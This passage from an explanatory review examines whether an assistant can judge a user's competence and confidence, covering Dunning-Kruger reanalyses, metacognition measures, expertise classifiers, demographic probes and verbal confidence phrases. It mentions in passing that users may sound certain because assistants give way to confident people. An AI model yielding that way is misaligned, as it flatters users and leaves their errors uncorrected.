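| Metacognitive bias | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Poorer performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. But, like Carla, they seemed to use the information they had as well as the better performers did. They were also less confident than the better performers, even after the adjustment for having fewer right answers.

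The poorest performers may have been too confident. They scored barely above chance, yet their average confidence rating was about 2.3, close to the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues reply that the best performers also averaged about 2.3 on the puzzles they got wrong, so this may just be how people rate a guess. People may save the lowest rating for answers they think are wrong. That is plausible, but "very uncertain" and "very certain" don't correspond to particular probabilities, so we can't say whether 2.3 was too high. The ratings show that poor performers were less confident than good ones, but they don't rule out overconfidence.

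McIntosh and colleagues then used path analysis to examine what produced the Dunning-Kruger pattern. This method splits a correlation into the routes by which one thing might affect another. Skill could affect people's errors about their rank through their test performance or through their sensitivity, efficiency and bias. The total effect was −0.54, made up of −0.69 through performance and +0.15 through the three metacognitive measures together. Negative effects contribute to the pattern and positive ones reduce it, so differences in metacognition made it slightly weaker.

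The results for errors about scores were less clear. In the model the researchers had planned in advance, no single route was statistically significant, and the estimate for metacognition was small and in the opposite direction (−0.12). After they dropped the weakest routes, the estimates were −0.45 for performance and +0.15 for sensitivity.

They also report, from an unplanned analysis, that a model with no metacognition did far better. I wouldn't put any weight on this, because they compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which can only rank models that predict the same variables, and the simpler models had fewer variables to predict. The criterion fell by about 1,300 to 1,400 for each variable they removed, and it would have fallen by roughly as much whether or not the variable mattered.

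The large effect of performance also arises partly because error is calculated by subtraction, which is roughly the point McIntosh and colleagues make. People's estimates of their rank and score correlated only 0.43 and 0.47 with the actual values, and when the correlation is this weak, the size of the error depends mostly on the score.

They allow for one exception, a person who consistently follows a wrong rule and may be both wrong and very confident. Dunning expects the pattern to be strongest in this same case.

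### Less confident, but by how much?

The same pattern appeared outside the university. In their October 2026 study, McIntosh and colleagues gave 537 British adults a quiz of 30 true-or-false statements, such as "antibiotics can kill viruses". Knowledge correlated 0.26 with metacognitive bias. On the four-point confidence scale, where 2 meant "a little confident" and 3 meant "mostly confident", the fitted line rises from 2.0 for the lowest score in the sample, 28%, to 2.7 for the highest, 97%.

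This is evidence against the stereotype that ignorant people are surer than experts. It is weaker evidence that the less knowledgeable people were well calibrated. Random guessing would score about 50% on a true-or-false test, so even "a little confident" seems too confident for someone who scores 28%. A correlation of 0.26 is also weak enough that many people could know little and be very sure of it.

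The study measured bias but not efficiency, because the quiz didn't meet the assumptions needed to calculate meta-d'. It therefore can't show whether less knowledgeable people were worse at using the information they had. Their confidence did differ less between right and wrong answers, because people at all levels of knowledge had low confidence in their wrong answers, but only the more knowledgeable were much more confident in their right ones.

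### Less information or less insight?

McIntosh and colleagues and Jansen and colleagues both conclude that people who do badly are worse at telling whether they are right. Jansen and colleagues, whose model favoured a higher rate of misjudged answers among low scorers, see their result as support for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, but McIntosh and colleagues say that theirs refutes it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as poor insight. When a student can't see that she has broken a grammar rule she never learned, Dunning counts this as a failure of self-evaluation. In McIntosh and colleagues' terms, her sensitivity is low but her efficiency may be good, because she lacks the information rather than the ability to use it.

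Jansen and colleagues inferred their error rate from people's estimates of their total scores, not from their confidence in each answer. The rate is closer to sensitivity than to efficiency, since it doesn't adjust for how much information people had. Low scorers could therefore misjudge more of their answers, as Jansen and colleagues found, while using what they know as efficiently as everyone else.

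The other disagreement is about whether poor sensitivity makes people overestimate themselves. Jansen and colleagues think it contributes, although including this effect improves their model's fit only slightly. McIntosh and colleagues find no contribution but accept that something related to skill might explain a small part of the pattern.

On either account, a beginner's confidence is a less reliable sign of whether an answer is right than an expert's. The same is true of their doubt, because someone with poor sensitivity also fails to recognise their right answers. An assistant that discounted a beginner's "I'm sure" but accepted their "I'm probably wrong" would be inconsistent.

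### How far to trust the measures

The finding that efficiency doesn't depend on skill is only as reliable as the ratio used to measure efficiency. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using existing data from perception experiments. In one test, Rahnev lowered some confidence ratings on right answers and raised some on wrong ones, and every measure fell as it should. Altering the ratings for 2% of the answers in one dataset lowered average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98.

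The measures did less well at separating metacognition from task difficulty. Meta-d' and the other unadjusted measures rose sharply on easier tasks, which is why researchers adjust them. Subtracting d' from meta-d' overcorrected, so people seemed to have less insight on easy tasks. Dividing meta-d' by d' worked better but still overcorrected slightly.

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found a similar drift in a much larger collection of experiments with 6,912 participants. The ratio fell by about 0.08 for each one-point rise in d'. A measure that tends to fall as performance rises could hide a small real improvement in efficiency. Guggenmos raises this possibility and cites Jansen and colleagues' finding as support. The Edinburgh correlation of −0.13 therefore rules out a strong link between skill and efficiency more convincingly than a weak one.

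The ratio is also unstable when d' is close to zero. If someone's meta-d' is 0.3 and their measured d' is 0.1, the ratio is 3, but if a few lucky answers raise d' to 0.3, the ratio drops to 1. McIntosh and colleagues had to remove six people with extreme ratios, all of them poor performers. Even among people with at least 400 answers and a d' above 0.5, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had negative ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. Rahnev recommends tasks with a d' above 1 (about 69% accuracy when there are two options), and Guggenmos recommends about 80% accuracy. So the measure works worst for people who barely do better than chance, the group the Dunning-Kruger dispute is about.

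Measuring metacognition reliably also takes many answers from each person. Rahnev compared scores from each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials, and found that they correlated poorly when the measures used 50 trials (an average of 0.42) but well when they used 100 (0.86). Guggenmos, who included experiments that mixed several conditions, found correlations of 0.6 or less for the ratio with fewer than 400 trials, and recommends using at least 400.

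Agreement within a session doesn't guarantee agreement between days. Rahnev looked at 70 people who did the same task on six days, deciding whether a display contained more Xs or Os. These are the correlations between days for efficiency:

| Trials used each day | Correlation between days |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.42 |

Even after 400 answers, a person's efficiency on one day poorly predicted their efficiency on another. Average confidence was much more stable, with correlations between days above 0.86 however many trials Rahnev used. These figures come from a single dataset, but other evidence also suggests that confidence can be measured reliably. In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* (2024), 120 volunteers played a 40-question game 15 times over eight weeks. Reliability was 0.86 for their average confidence in their answers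 and 0.71 for their estimates of their overall performance.

### From one task to another

An assistant that learned how well someone judges their own spreadsheets might apply that to their essays. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested whether metacognition carries over from one kind of task to another. They gave 181 people four tasks: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, comparing numbers of dots, and manipulating short strings of letters and numbers. Each task had 40 questions, and participants rated their confidence after every answer.

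Mazancieux and colleagues found that people who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.39. The correlations for efficiency depended on how the researchers estimated it. When they analysed everyone together, using the group's data to steady each person's estimate, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, which would suggest a substantial shared ability. When they calculated efficiency separately for each person, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.25.

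They argue that the group model is more accurate with so few questions, and their simulations support this. But they chose it after collecting the data, in place of the analysis they had registered. Even if they are right about people in general, 40 answers are still too few to measure one person's efficiency with this model.

*Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* (2022) reports a bigger contrast. Among 473 people, the correlation between tasks was 0.52 for overall confidence, 0.16 for meta-d' and 0.09 for efficiency. Some of this difference may be because confidence measurements are less noisy. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder* (2023) describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether metacognitive performance carries over between tasks, and *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and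 compulsivity extend across perception and memory* (2025) suggests that the answer depends on the measure.

General ability doesn't seem to predict metacognitive efficiency either. *Developmental trajectories of metacognitive processing and executive function* (2020) found that efficiency was almost unrelated to performance on other tests, including Raven's matrices, a reasoning test much like the Edinburgh puzzles. Noise in the efficiency scores could explain some of that. Still, an assistant that noticed a user was clever would have little reason to infer that they were also good at knowing when they were wrong.

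### What a conversation could supply

Most of these measures need something that ordinary conversations don't contain:

| Measure | What it needs | Could a conversation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| d' | Many answers to two-choice questions, all marked | No |
| Meta-d' | The same, with a confidence rating for each answer | No |
| Efficiency | Both of these, ideally from at least 400 answers | No |
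| Metacognitive bias | Confidence ratings for answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong | Only roughly, if the assistant can check many claims |
| Average confidence | Some sign of confidence in each of many claims | Roughly |
| Confidence in one claim | The person's words about that claim | Roughly |

Teaching software that already marks students' answers could also ask how sure they are of each one. A general assistant mostly sees only what people choose to bring it. They may ask about the parts of their work they doubt and never mention the parts they feel sure of, or they may express confidence only when they expect an argument. Average confidence across those messages wouldn't be comparable to the average from an experiment in which everyone rates their confidence in every answer.

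When the A/B tester says they are "certain", an assistant can roughly gauge their confidence in this result, but it can't tell whether they are usually less certain when they are wrong. With a longer record, it might learn that they tend to sound sure, which is probably the most stable fact it could learn about their metacognition. The assistant still wouldn't know whether they were overconfident, because people who usually sound sure may also usually be right.

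## Estimating what a user knows from what they write

To tell whether a user's confidence is justified, an assistant also needs some idea of how much they know. Its only evidence is their messages and, sometimes, a record of how they typed them.

### Terms, questions, errors, history and typing

Technical terms are the most obvious cue. Someone who mentions "stopping boundaries" has probably come across the problem of checking an A/B test repeatedly. But people can also copy terms they don't understand. Park and colleagues gave 40 students printed instructions for researching topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. The business task covered issues such as the "elimination of investments in subsidiaries against equity". One student, who had rated their earlier business questions at novice level, sent a message listing these issues in almost the same words. Someone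 who saw only that message might have thought the student knew accounting well.

The type of question can mislead too. Beginners often ask what something means, while more experienced people tend to ask about applications and special cases. ExPerT, the system that Park and colleagues built, relies partly on this difference. It instructs the language model GPT-4.1 to lower its estimate of the user's expertise by one level when someone asks for a definition, and allows it to raise the estimate by one level for a question about edge cases. But experts also ask simple questions, perhaps to save time or to find wording for a client. One student who claimed expert knowledge of the topic wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". A version of the system that used only the text classed this student as a novice because the request was so broad.

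Errors are probably the best evidence in the text, because an assistant can check them against the facts. If the A/B tester wrote that p = 0.04 means a 96% chance that the new page is better, they would be wrong about p-values, whatever their job title. But the mistake could be a slip, and the assistant could infer little from it about how well they design experiments.

Omissions are much weaker evidence. The A/B tester doesn't mention whether they fixed the end date in advance. Suppose half of the people who run such tests know that this matters, and 60% of those who know would still leave it out of a message about polishing prose. Those who don't know won't mention it. With these invented figures, the omission lowers the chance that this user knows about stopping rules from 50% to 37.5%, which is hardly enough to justify a different reply.

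A longer history gives an assistant more evidence of what a user knows, as long as the subject stays the same. One of the students rated a chemistry question at novice level and a computer science question at intermediate level. Within a session, some students also raised their ratings as a topic became familiar, and some lowered them when they met something unexpected. A profile based on last month's questions could therefore underestimate someone who has studied since.

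ExPerT also uses typing rhythm, measuring how long people hold each key, how long they pause between keys and how often they press backspace. On average, students who rated themselves higher typed technical terms faster and more evenly. The signal is noisy, though. In one example, the average gap between keypresses in the word "Explain" was over four seconds, with a standard deviation of more than 21 seconds, presumably because of one long pause. The student may have been struggling with the chemistry or just reading the instructions. Park and colleagues warn that tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can also change how people type.

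Typing rhythm has another drawback for detecting overconfidence. Park and colleagues treat fluent typing as a sign of confidence as well as knowledge. An assistant that took confident typing, or words like "certain", as evidence of competence would miss users whose confidence exceeds their competence.

All these cues depend on the user having written the message. People paste in colleagues' reports, error messages and paragraphs that another AI has rewritten. Pasting removes the typing rhythm, and AI editing can remove the mistakes and add the right terms. An assistant might then estimate the colleague's or the other AI's competence instead of the user's. Park and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so their results don't show how often this would happen or how much it would matter.

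### How ExPerT got its best result

Before sending each question, the students rated their expertise in the topic as novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient or expert. ExPerT predicted each rating. Park and colleagues numbered the levels from one to five and measured how far off the predictions were on average.

They compared ExPerT with several other methods, including a classifier from Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*. It reads all of a person's questions from one session together and assigns a single level. These are some of the results, along with the error from always answering "novice", which follows from the number of questions at each level:

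| Method | Rated examples from the same student | Mean error, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| ExPerT, using text and typing | 10 | 0.398 |
| Text only | 10 | 0.488 |
| Typing only | 10 | 0.790 |
| Always answering "novice" | None | 0.947 |
| Session-level classifier | None | 1.307 |

Typing contributed only 0.09 of the improvement that brought ExPerT's average error to 0.4 of a level. The ten examples, each containing another question from the same student and the student's rating of it, probably mattered much more. ExPerT's prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to start from the level that best fits those examples and, by default, to move at most one level up or down. The students sent about 32 questions each, so the system received nearly a third of a typical student's ratings before predicting another.

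None of the baselines predicts a student's rating by repeating the one they gave most often in the examples. That would be a useful comparison, because people who call themselves novices on ten questions will often do so on the eleventh. Without it, we can't tell how much of ExPerT's accuracy comes from interpreting the new question.

Always predicting "novice" does fairly well because the students gave that rating to 651 of the 1,270 questions. The session-level classifier did worse, mostly because it tended to predict "intermediate". The comparison is rough, since Park and colleagues scored this classifier against ratings combined across each session.

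ExPerT performed worse when its examples came from other students, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may be less reliable with a new user. It was also much better at recognising self-described novices than experts. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 0.86 for novices, 0.54 for beginners and 0.43 for experts. The expert score is uncertain because only 45 questions had an expert rating.

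### Competence or self-assessment?

The more serious problem is that ExPerT's labels are self-assessments rather than measures of competence.

If a student with a beginner's knowledge rates it as proficient, ExPerT is scored as exactly right for predicting "proficient" and two levels off for predicting "beginner", even though "beginner" is correct. An assistant that used the "proficient" prediction as its estimate of the student's competence would find no overconfidence, because the prediction matches the self-rating. Training or choosing a system to do better on these self-ratings therefore makes it worse at finding people who misjudge themselves. A system trained this way would also learn to accept the low self-assessment of the second A/B tester, who ran a sound test but said they were "not really a numbers person".

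How much this matters depends on how closely people's ratings follow their knowledge. Park and colleagues have some evidence on this from a nine-question multiple-choice quiz. They grouped students by how they rated their overall expertise in each task:

| Self-rating for the task | Average quiz score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Novice | 5.1 to 5.8, depending on the task |
| Proficient or expert | Above 7 in every task |

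So the ratings do reflect knowledge to some extent. Park and colleagues conclude that self-perceived expertise "reliably predicts task-specific knowledge", but the quiz can't support much more than a difference between group averages. Few students rated themselves proficient or expert. A group that averaged above seven could still include a student who scored four and thought they were an expert, and an assistant looking for overconfidence would need to find that student.

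Students also took the quiz after using the chatbot to study the same topics for 25 minutes per task, so their scores measure what they learned as well as what they knew when they wrote their questions. Some novices may have learned a lot from the chatbot, which would make the initial differences in knowledge look smaller.

Park and colleagues compared the quiz scores with the overall rating for each task, but they don't report a comparison with the ratings for individual questions or with ExPerT's predictions. They had both predictions and scores for the same 40 students, so they could have checked whether ExPerT predicted scores better than the students' own ratings did. If it did, that would be some reason to think it could correct a mistaken self-assessment.

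### Copilot conversations and Slack messages

Palta and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, rather than self-ratings, to estimate users' expertise in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They gave the model only the user's side of each conversation, and it labelled 63.9% of users as novices and 1.6% as experts.

Nobody independently measured what these people knew, so nobody can say how many labels were right. The high share of novices is plausible, since people often ask an assistant about things they don't know. A cardiologist asking about tax may well be a novice at tax. But the high share is also partly a result of the definitions GPT-4-Turbo received, in which novices may ask vague or general questions. People ask short, general questions for many reasons. More than a quarter of the conversations were about creative writing and editing, where a request may reveal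 very little about how well the person writes.

To check the labels, three of the researchers each read 50 conversations and sorted users into beginners, intermediates and experts. They used three levels because five were very hard to tell apart. A three-level version of the classifier matched their labels at least 70% of the time. This suggests GPT-4-Turbo classifies users roughly as the researchers do, though both could be wrong about a user's actual expertise.

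Seventy percent agreement also means less when most users get the same label. In the full results, novices and beginners together make up 76.5% of users. If the three-level version counted them all as beginners, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 62% of the time. The sample the researchers read may have had a different mix, but 70% agreement still allows for many mistakes about individuals.

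Palta and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo estimate each user's level from Copilot's replies alone. This estimate was higher than the one from the user's messages in 57.4% of conversations and lower in 4.2%. They interpret the higher estimates as cases where Copilot overestimated the user, but Copilot might also have written most of its replies at the same level regardless of who was asking. Without knowing what the users knew, we can't tell which estimate was closer.

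Slack, a workplace messaging service, offers a much longer record of each person. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) analyzes 27,188 Slack messages that 43 employees of one company sent over seven and a half years. Seven language models picked out terms related to each person's skills and judged whether the person knew them. Then 27 of the employees rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

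The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and the worst, GPT-4o, by 33. Watanabe and Ishimaru don't compare these errors with a constant guess. If the employees' ratings had been spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would have given an average error of about 26 points, and five of the seven models had larger errors than that. The real ratings may have been distributed quite differently, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how hard the task was.

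More messages didn't help much either. The number per person ranged from three to 10,819. The models made fairly large errors for people who had written very little, but among the rest, accuracy didn't improve steadily with the number of messages. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of what people write on Slack is acknowledgements, small talk and arrangements, which reveal little about their skills. People also know things that they rarely have reason to mention at work.

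The models' instructions may have made this worse because they define "unknown" as insufficient evidence that the person knows something. A database specialist who mentions a database in passing could therefore get the same label as someone who doesn't know what a database is. An assistant that read this label as a sign of low competence would underestimate users who know a subject but haven't shown it.

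The Slack study shares ExPerT's problem of using self-ratings as the truth. If an employee overrates their Python skills, an accurate model will look too pessimistic. The stronger language models now available may well draw better inferences from the same messages, but with these labels, researchers still couldn't tell whether a model was estimating people's actual skills or their own opinion of those skills.

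### Role-played and real conversations

Some researchers have looked inside language models for signs that they estimate who their users are. They use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. If a probe can predict a user's education from the activations, the activations contain information about education.

Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes of Llama-2-Chat identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy in conversations where a language model played the user. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a classifier given only short sequences of characters or words from the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were written to reveal each attribute, so their wording was enough to identify it. Garg concludes that the probes'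 high scores don't show whether the model represents the user's attributes.

The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a probe for age that classes the message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" as a child's, which shows how obvious such cues can be. Probes did well on conversations written by GPT-3.5, but when the experimenter asked the small model under study how old the user was, it overwhelmingly answered "child". An assistant may therefore be unable to use information that a probe can find.

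Real conversations are much harder. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They asked the model Kimi K2.6 to infer facts about each user that the user had reported separately. It answered for 7,481 of the conversations. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which is the percentage of correct answers when each person gets exactly one label:

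| Attribute | Always naming the commonest class | Random guessing | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 59.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| English proficiency | 58.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Gender | 49.8 | 33.3 | 58.6 |
| Age | 52.8 | 33.3 | 50.5 |

Kimi did no better than random guessing at estimating people's education, and far worse than a program that gave everyone the same answer. It did best on English proficiency, which people reveal in every sentence they write in English. An assistant could easily mistake that proficiency for competence in the subject. For example, a statistician writing in a second language may make grammatical errors in a sound analysis.

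Probes also did much worse on real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained them on two smaller models, using PRISM and a second collection of real conversations. The highest F1 scores for any attribute were around 40 out of 100 when the probes chose among all the classes, and around 70 when they chose between two equally common classes, where guessing would score about 50.

This was a fairly demanding test. Neplenbroek and colleagues turned off Kimi's thinking mode, which lets it reason before answering, to save computing costs. PRISM's creators had also asked people to discuss their values or a controversial topic in about 61% of the conversations. A conversation about abortion probably reveals less about someone's schooling than a request for help with a dissertation. Kimi might do better on the work people normally bring to an assistant, but the near-perfect scores on role-played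 conversations don't give us reason to expect that.

Even a perfect estimate of a user's education would be a poor guide to their competence. The A/B tester might have a doctorate in history, or they might have left school at 16 and run experiments for ten years. Park and colleagues studied people with very similar educations, all at least third-year university students, and the participants' self-ratings still ranged from novice to expert. You can't tell whether someone understands goodwill in a set of accounts from the fact that they are a student.

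### When someone marks the answers

Tutoring software has a better way to check its estimates. In *knowledge tracing*, the software estimates what a student has mastered from their answers so far, predicts how they will do on the next question, then checks whether the prediction was right.

*FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing such predictions, shows how much more information this software has than a general assistant. For each question, the dataset records the student's answer, the correct answer, the skills involved, how many hints the student used and whether they looked at the solution first.

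Conversation makes this harder because, as Adak and colleagues point out, students reveal what they know in free-form language. Recent systems estimate students' knowledge from what they say to a tutor. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) describes one that predicts whether a student will correctly answer the tutor's next task. It estimates the task's difficulty separately from the student's knowledge. In one example, a student's estimated knowledge is 0.64, and task difficulty rises from 0.62 to 0.72. The student gets the harder task wrong, but the estimate of their knowledge continues to rise because they are still learning. A system that ignored difficulty might have lowered its estimate.

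These estimates are easier to trust than ExPerT's because they can be checked against students' answers, which are right or wrong however confident the students are. The tutor also chooses the questions, so the evidence isn't limited to what students bring up. And because each answer tests a fairly narrow skill, the tutor can correct a mistaken estimate within a few questions. The A/B tester, by contrast, might discuss the experiment at length without answering any question that could be marked right or wrong.

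However, a student's next answer in a conversation is a worse measure of what they know than a separate test. In one approach that Adak and colleagues describe, a language model also estimates whether each answer is correct, so its mistakes can end up in the correctness labels. The tutor's help can also affect the answer. Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, found that the tutor's strategy was highly indicative of how students did. A student who answers correctly just after the tutor has explained the method may not be able to do it alone the next day.

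## Reading a user's confidence from their words

An assistant can misjudge a user's confidence even when the user states it. The A/B tester wrote that they were "certain" the new page wins, which makes their confidence look easier to judge than their competence, about which they revealed very little. But people write "I'm certain" for reasons other than being certain, and even those who sincerely describe how sure they are mean different probabilities by the same words.

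### What "I'm certain" might express

The user may privately be certain enough to bet on the new page at almost any odds. An assistant needs to know this private confidence to judge the user's calibration.

They may also write "certain" for social reasons. They might be only about 80% sure but have a manager who wants a decision, and use the word to show that they will stand behind the result. Or they may want the assistant to polish the summary without arguing, and have found that assistants give way to people who sound sure.

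Eyewitnesses face similar pressures when they pick someone out of a police lineup. *Interpreting eyewitness confidence* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2024) describes the witness's statement of confidence as part of a social exchange. Witnesses can become more confident when the officer confirms their choice. Prosecutors prefer witnesses to express confidence in words because any number below 100% can suggest reasonable doubt, so a witness who is 95% sure and knows this has a good reason to say "certain".

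Finally, a message may sound confident just because it is short. Suppose the user had written, "New page wins, p = 0.04. Polish this." They may have left out their doubts to save typing. Automatic scoring can easily mistake this for certainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring expressed confidence that tells the model to rate a "succinct, decisive short answer" near 100. An assistant that applied this rule to its users would mistake short messages, such as those typed on a phone, for signs of overconfidence. In the actual message, brevity can't explain the word "certain", though it may explain why no qualification follows it.

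### Why counting hedges doesn't work

A *hedge*, such as "I think" or "it seems", weakens a writer's commitment to a claim. An *intensifier*, such as "very" or "completely", strengthens the word it goes with, including words of doubt ("very unsure"). A *verbal probability*, such as "likely" or "almost certain", expresses how likely something is without using a number.

The obvious approach is to count the hedges and treat them as doubt. Peer reviews give a way to check this, because many AI conferences ask reviewers to rate their confidence in their own review from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain). Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, analysed about 34,000 reviews and found these averages:

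| Reviewer's confidence | Words | Sentences | Hedged sentences | Share hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 | 354 | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| 3 | 435 | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 492 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 511 | 27 | 5 | 19% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the two before it, which are rounded. The most confident reviewers wrote the largest number of hedged sentences, mainly because their reviews were longer. The share of hedged sentences hardly changed with confidence. Short reviews tended to come from the least confident reviewers, which is the opposite of the assumption in the scoring prompt.

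Wu and colleagues suggest that experts hedge because they see more of a paper's limitations. People also hedge to be polite. One reviewer who chose "absolutely certain" still wrote that a method's running time "seems exponential". A user who writes "I might be missing something, but isn't this total wrong?" may likewise be quite sure the total is wrong.

### How sure is "fairly certain"?

Verbal probabilities look more promising because researchers can ask people to turn them into numbers. Greenspan and Loftus showed people statements supposedly made by eyewitnesses, such as "I am quite certain", and asked them to translate each one into a percentage. These are some of the results from their second study, which had 66 participants:

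| "I am…" | Average | Standard deviation | Readers who chose 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| completely certain | 89 | 16 | 77% |
| very certain | 81 | 12 | 59% |
| quite certain | 71 | 15 | 35% |
| fairly certain | 57 | 19 | 12% |
| somewhat certain | 55 | 20 | 11% |
| not at all certain | 21 | 27 | 2% |

The averages fall in a sensible order, but individual participants disagreed a lot, even after the researchers removed extreme answers. Only 53% took "completely certain" to mean 100%. When participants compared it with "extremely certain", 36% thought "completely" was stronger, 38% thought "extremely" was, and the rest saw no difference.

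This much disagreement can reverse an assistant's conclusion. Suppose a user is "fairly certain" of a claim, and people of their skill are right about such claims 70% of the time. If the assistant takes the phrase to mean 57%, the average, the user looks underconfident by 13 points. If the user meant 76%, one standard deviation higher, they are overconfident by six points.

Some probability words have no useful average. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe an earlier synthesis of 20 studies by Mosteller and Youtz, in which "possible" averaged about 37%, but readers had split into two groups, one putting it near zero and the other near 50%. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" also add up to only 85%, though opposites should add up to 100%.

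Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several such studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. In the table, "toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. Such a table is a good guide to how a typical reader will understand a word, but is less helpful for working out what a particular writer meant.

### Culture, profession, gender and second languages

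The confidence readers infer from wording also varies between languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to give the lowest and highest confidence that each of a set of answers, worded with different degrees of confidence, might express. The ranges were 22 to 29 points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain answers higher values than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain answers lower ones. Only seven to ten people per language provided usable ratings, and GPT-5 mini wrote the answers, so some of the differences may come from how it hedges in each language.

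Terranova and colleagues also cite linguistic research which found that Japanese speakers often soften claims to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to use more strengthening words. If people carry these habits into English, an assistant could mistake softened claims for doubt and strengthened ones for overprecision.

Using a second language can also make a person's confidence harder to read. Wu and colleagues note that hedging doesn't come naturally to many non-native writers of English, so they may sound blunter than they intend. In speech, non-native speakers may instead sound less sure than they are. Witnesses usually hesitate and hedge more when a memory is wrong, but *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews* points out that non-native speakers may do so because finding the words takes effort.

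Even people in the same profession can interpret hedging phrases differently. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) reports that experts rated such phrases too inconsistently for their numbers to be reliable. The certainty a phrase expresses also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" express different degrees of certainty.

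The evidence on gender is much thinner. *An evaluation of estimative uncertainty in large language models* found that models' interpretations of probability words diverged from people's when the prompts included gendered roles. This finding about models doesn't show whether men and women mean different things by "likely", so an assistant that knew a user's gender would still have no good basis for adjusting its estimate.

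### Testing a model against the writer's own number

Most of these studies measure how readers interpret a phrase. To test whether a model can infer a writer's confidence, researchers need people to describe their confidence in their own words and then rate it with a number. Eyewitness researchers have collected this kind of data.

In *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton trained a language model on statements from witnesses who had given their confidence both in words and as a number. The model classified each witness's confidence as low (up to 25%), medium, or high (75% or more), and was right 71% of the time on 4,541 statements from four other datasets. It was right 83% of the time when it only had to separate high confidence from everything else.

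No classifier could have labeled every statement correctly, because witnesses can use the same words for different levels of confidence. One may write "pretty confident" to mean 80% and another to mean 60%. In the largest dataset, these conflicts limited the possible accuracy to 85%, and the model's accuracy was 73%.

The witnesses' wording varied widely, even though the researchers had asked every witness about confidence in one specific decision and many included a number in their answer. Pennekamp, Mansour and Batstone (2024), in *Variability in verbal eyewitness confidence*, counted 781 different responses from 1,099 identifications. Confidence is harder to read when a user asks for edits, because the user hasn't been asked how sure they are and may mention it only in passing.

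Comparable tests from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability words. The models came close to the human averages for most of the words, although they put "possible" at about 51%. But the words weren't attributed to any writer, so the test couldn't show whether the models can infer a writer's actual confidence. The best of three tools that Terranova and colleagues built was off by 7.5 points on average, but it predicted how readers would interpret an answer.

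The data for a better test already exist. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 55,000 forecasts, each with a probability and the forecaster's written reasons. It used language models to score the quality of the reasoning and compared those scores with the forecasts' accuracy. To run the test, someone could hide the probabilities and ask a model to estimate them from the written reasons.

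A model may also confuse the writer's confidence with its own. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested whether models could judge how sure a speaker was, regardless of whether the speaker was right. Seven of the ten models translated uncertainty words into numbers much as people do, but their answers shifted depending on whether the statement was true. Models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the statement true themselves.

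This bias would be especially harmful in an assistant that looks for miscalibration, because it would make users look better calibrated than they are. The assistant would underestimate the confidence of users who are confident and wrong, and overestimate the confidence of users who are hesitant and right. Newer models may be less prone to this bias, but a test that uses isolated words can't show whether they are.

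### Capture-Calibrate-Coach

*Capture-Calibrate-Coach* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids some of these problems by asking students to write about what they understand and then testing them. The researchers developed it with data from 684 students in five classes of a 14-week university computing course. The students wrote a short reflection and took a test after each lecture.

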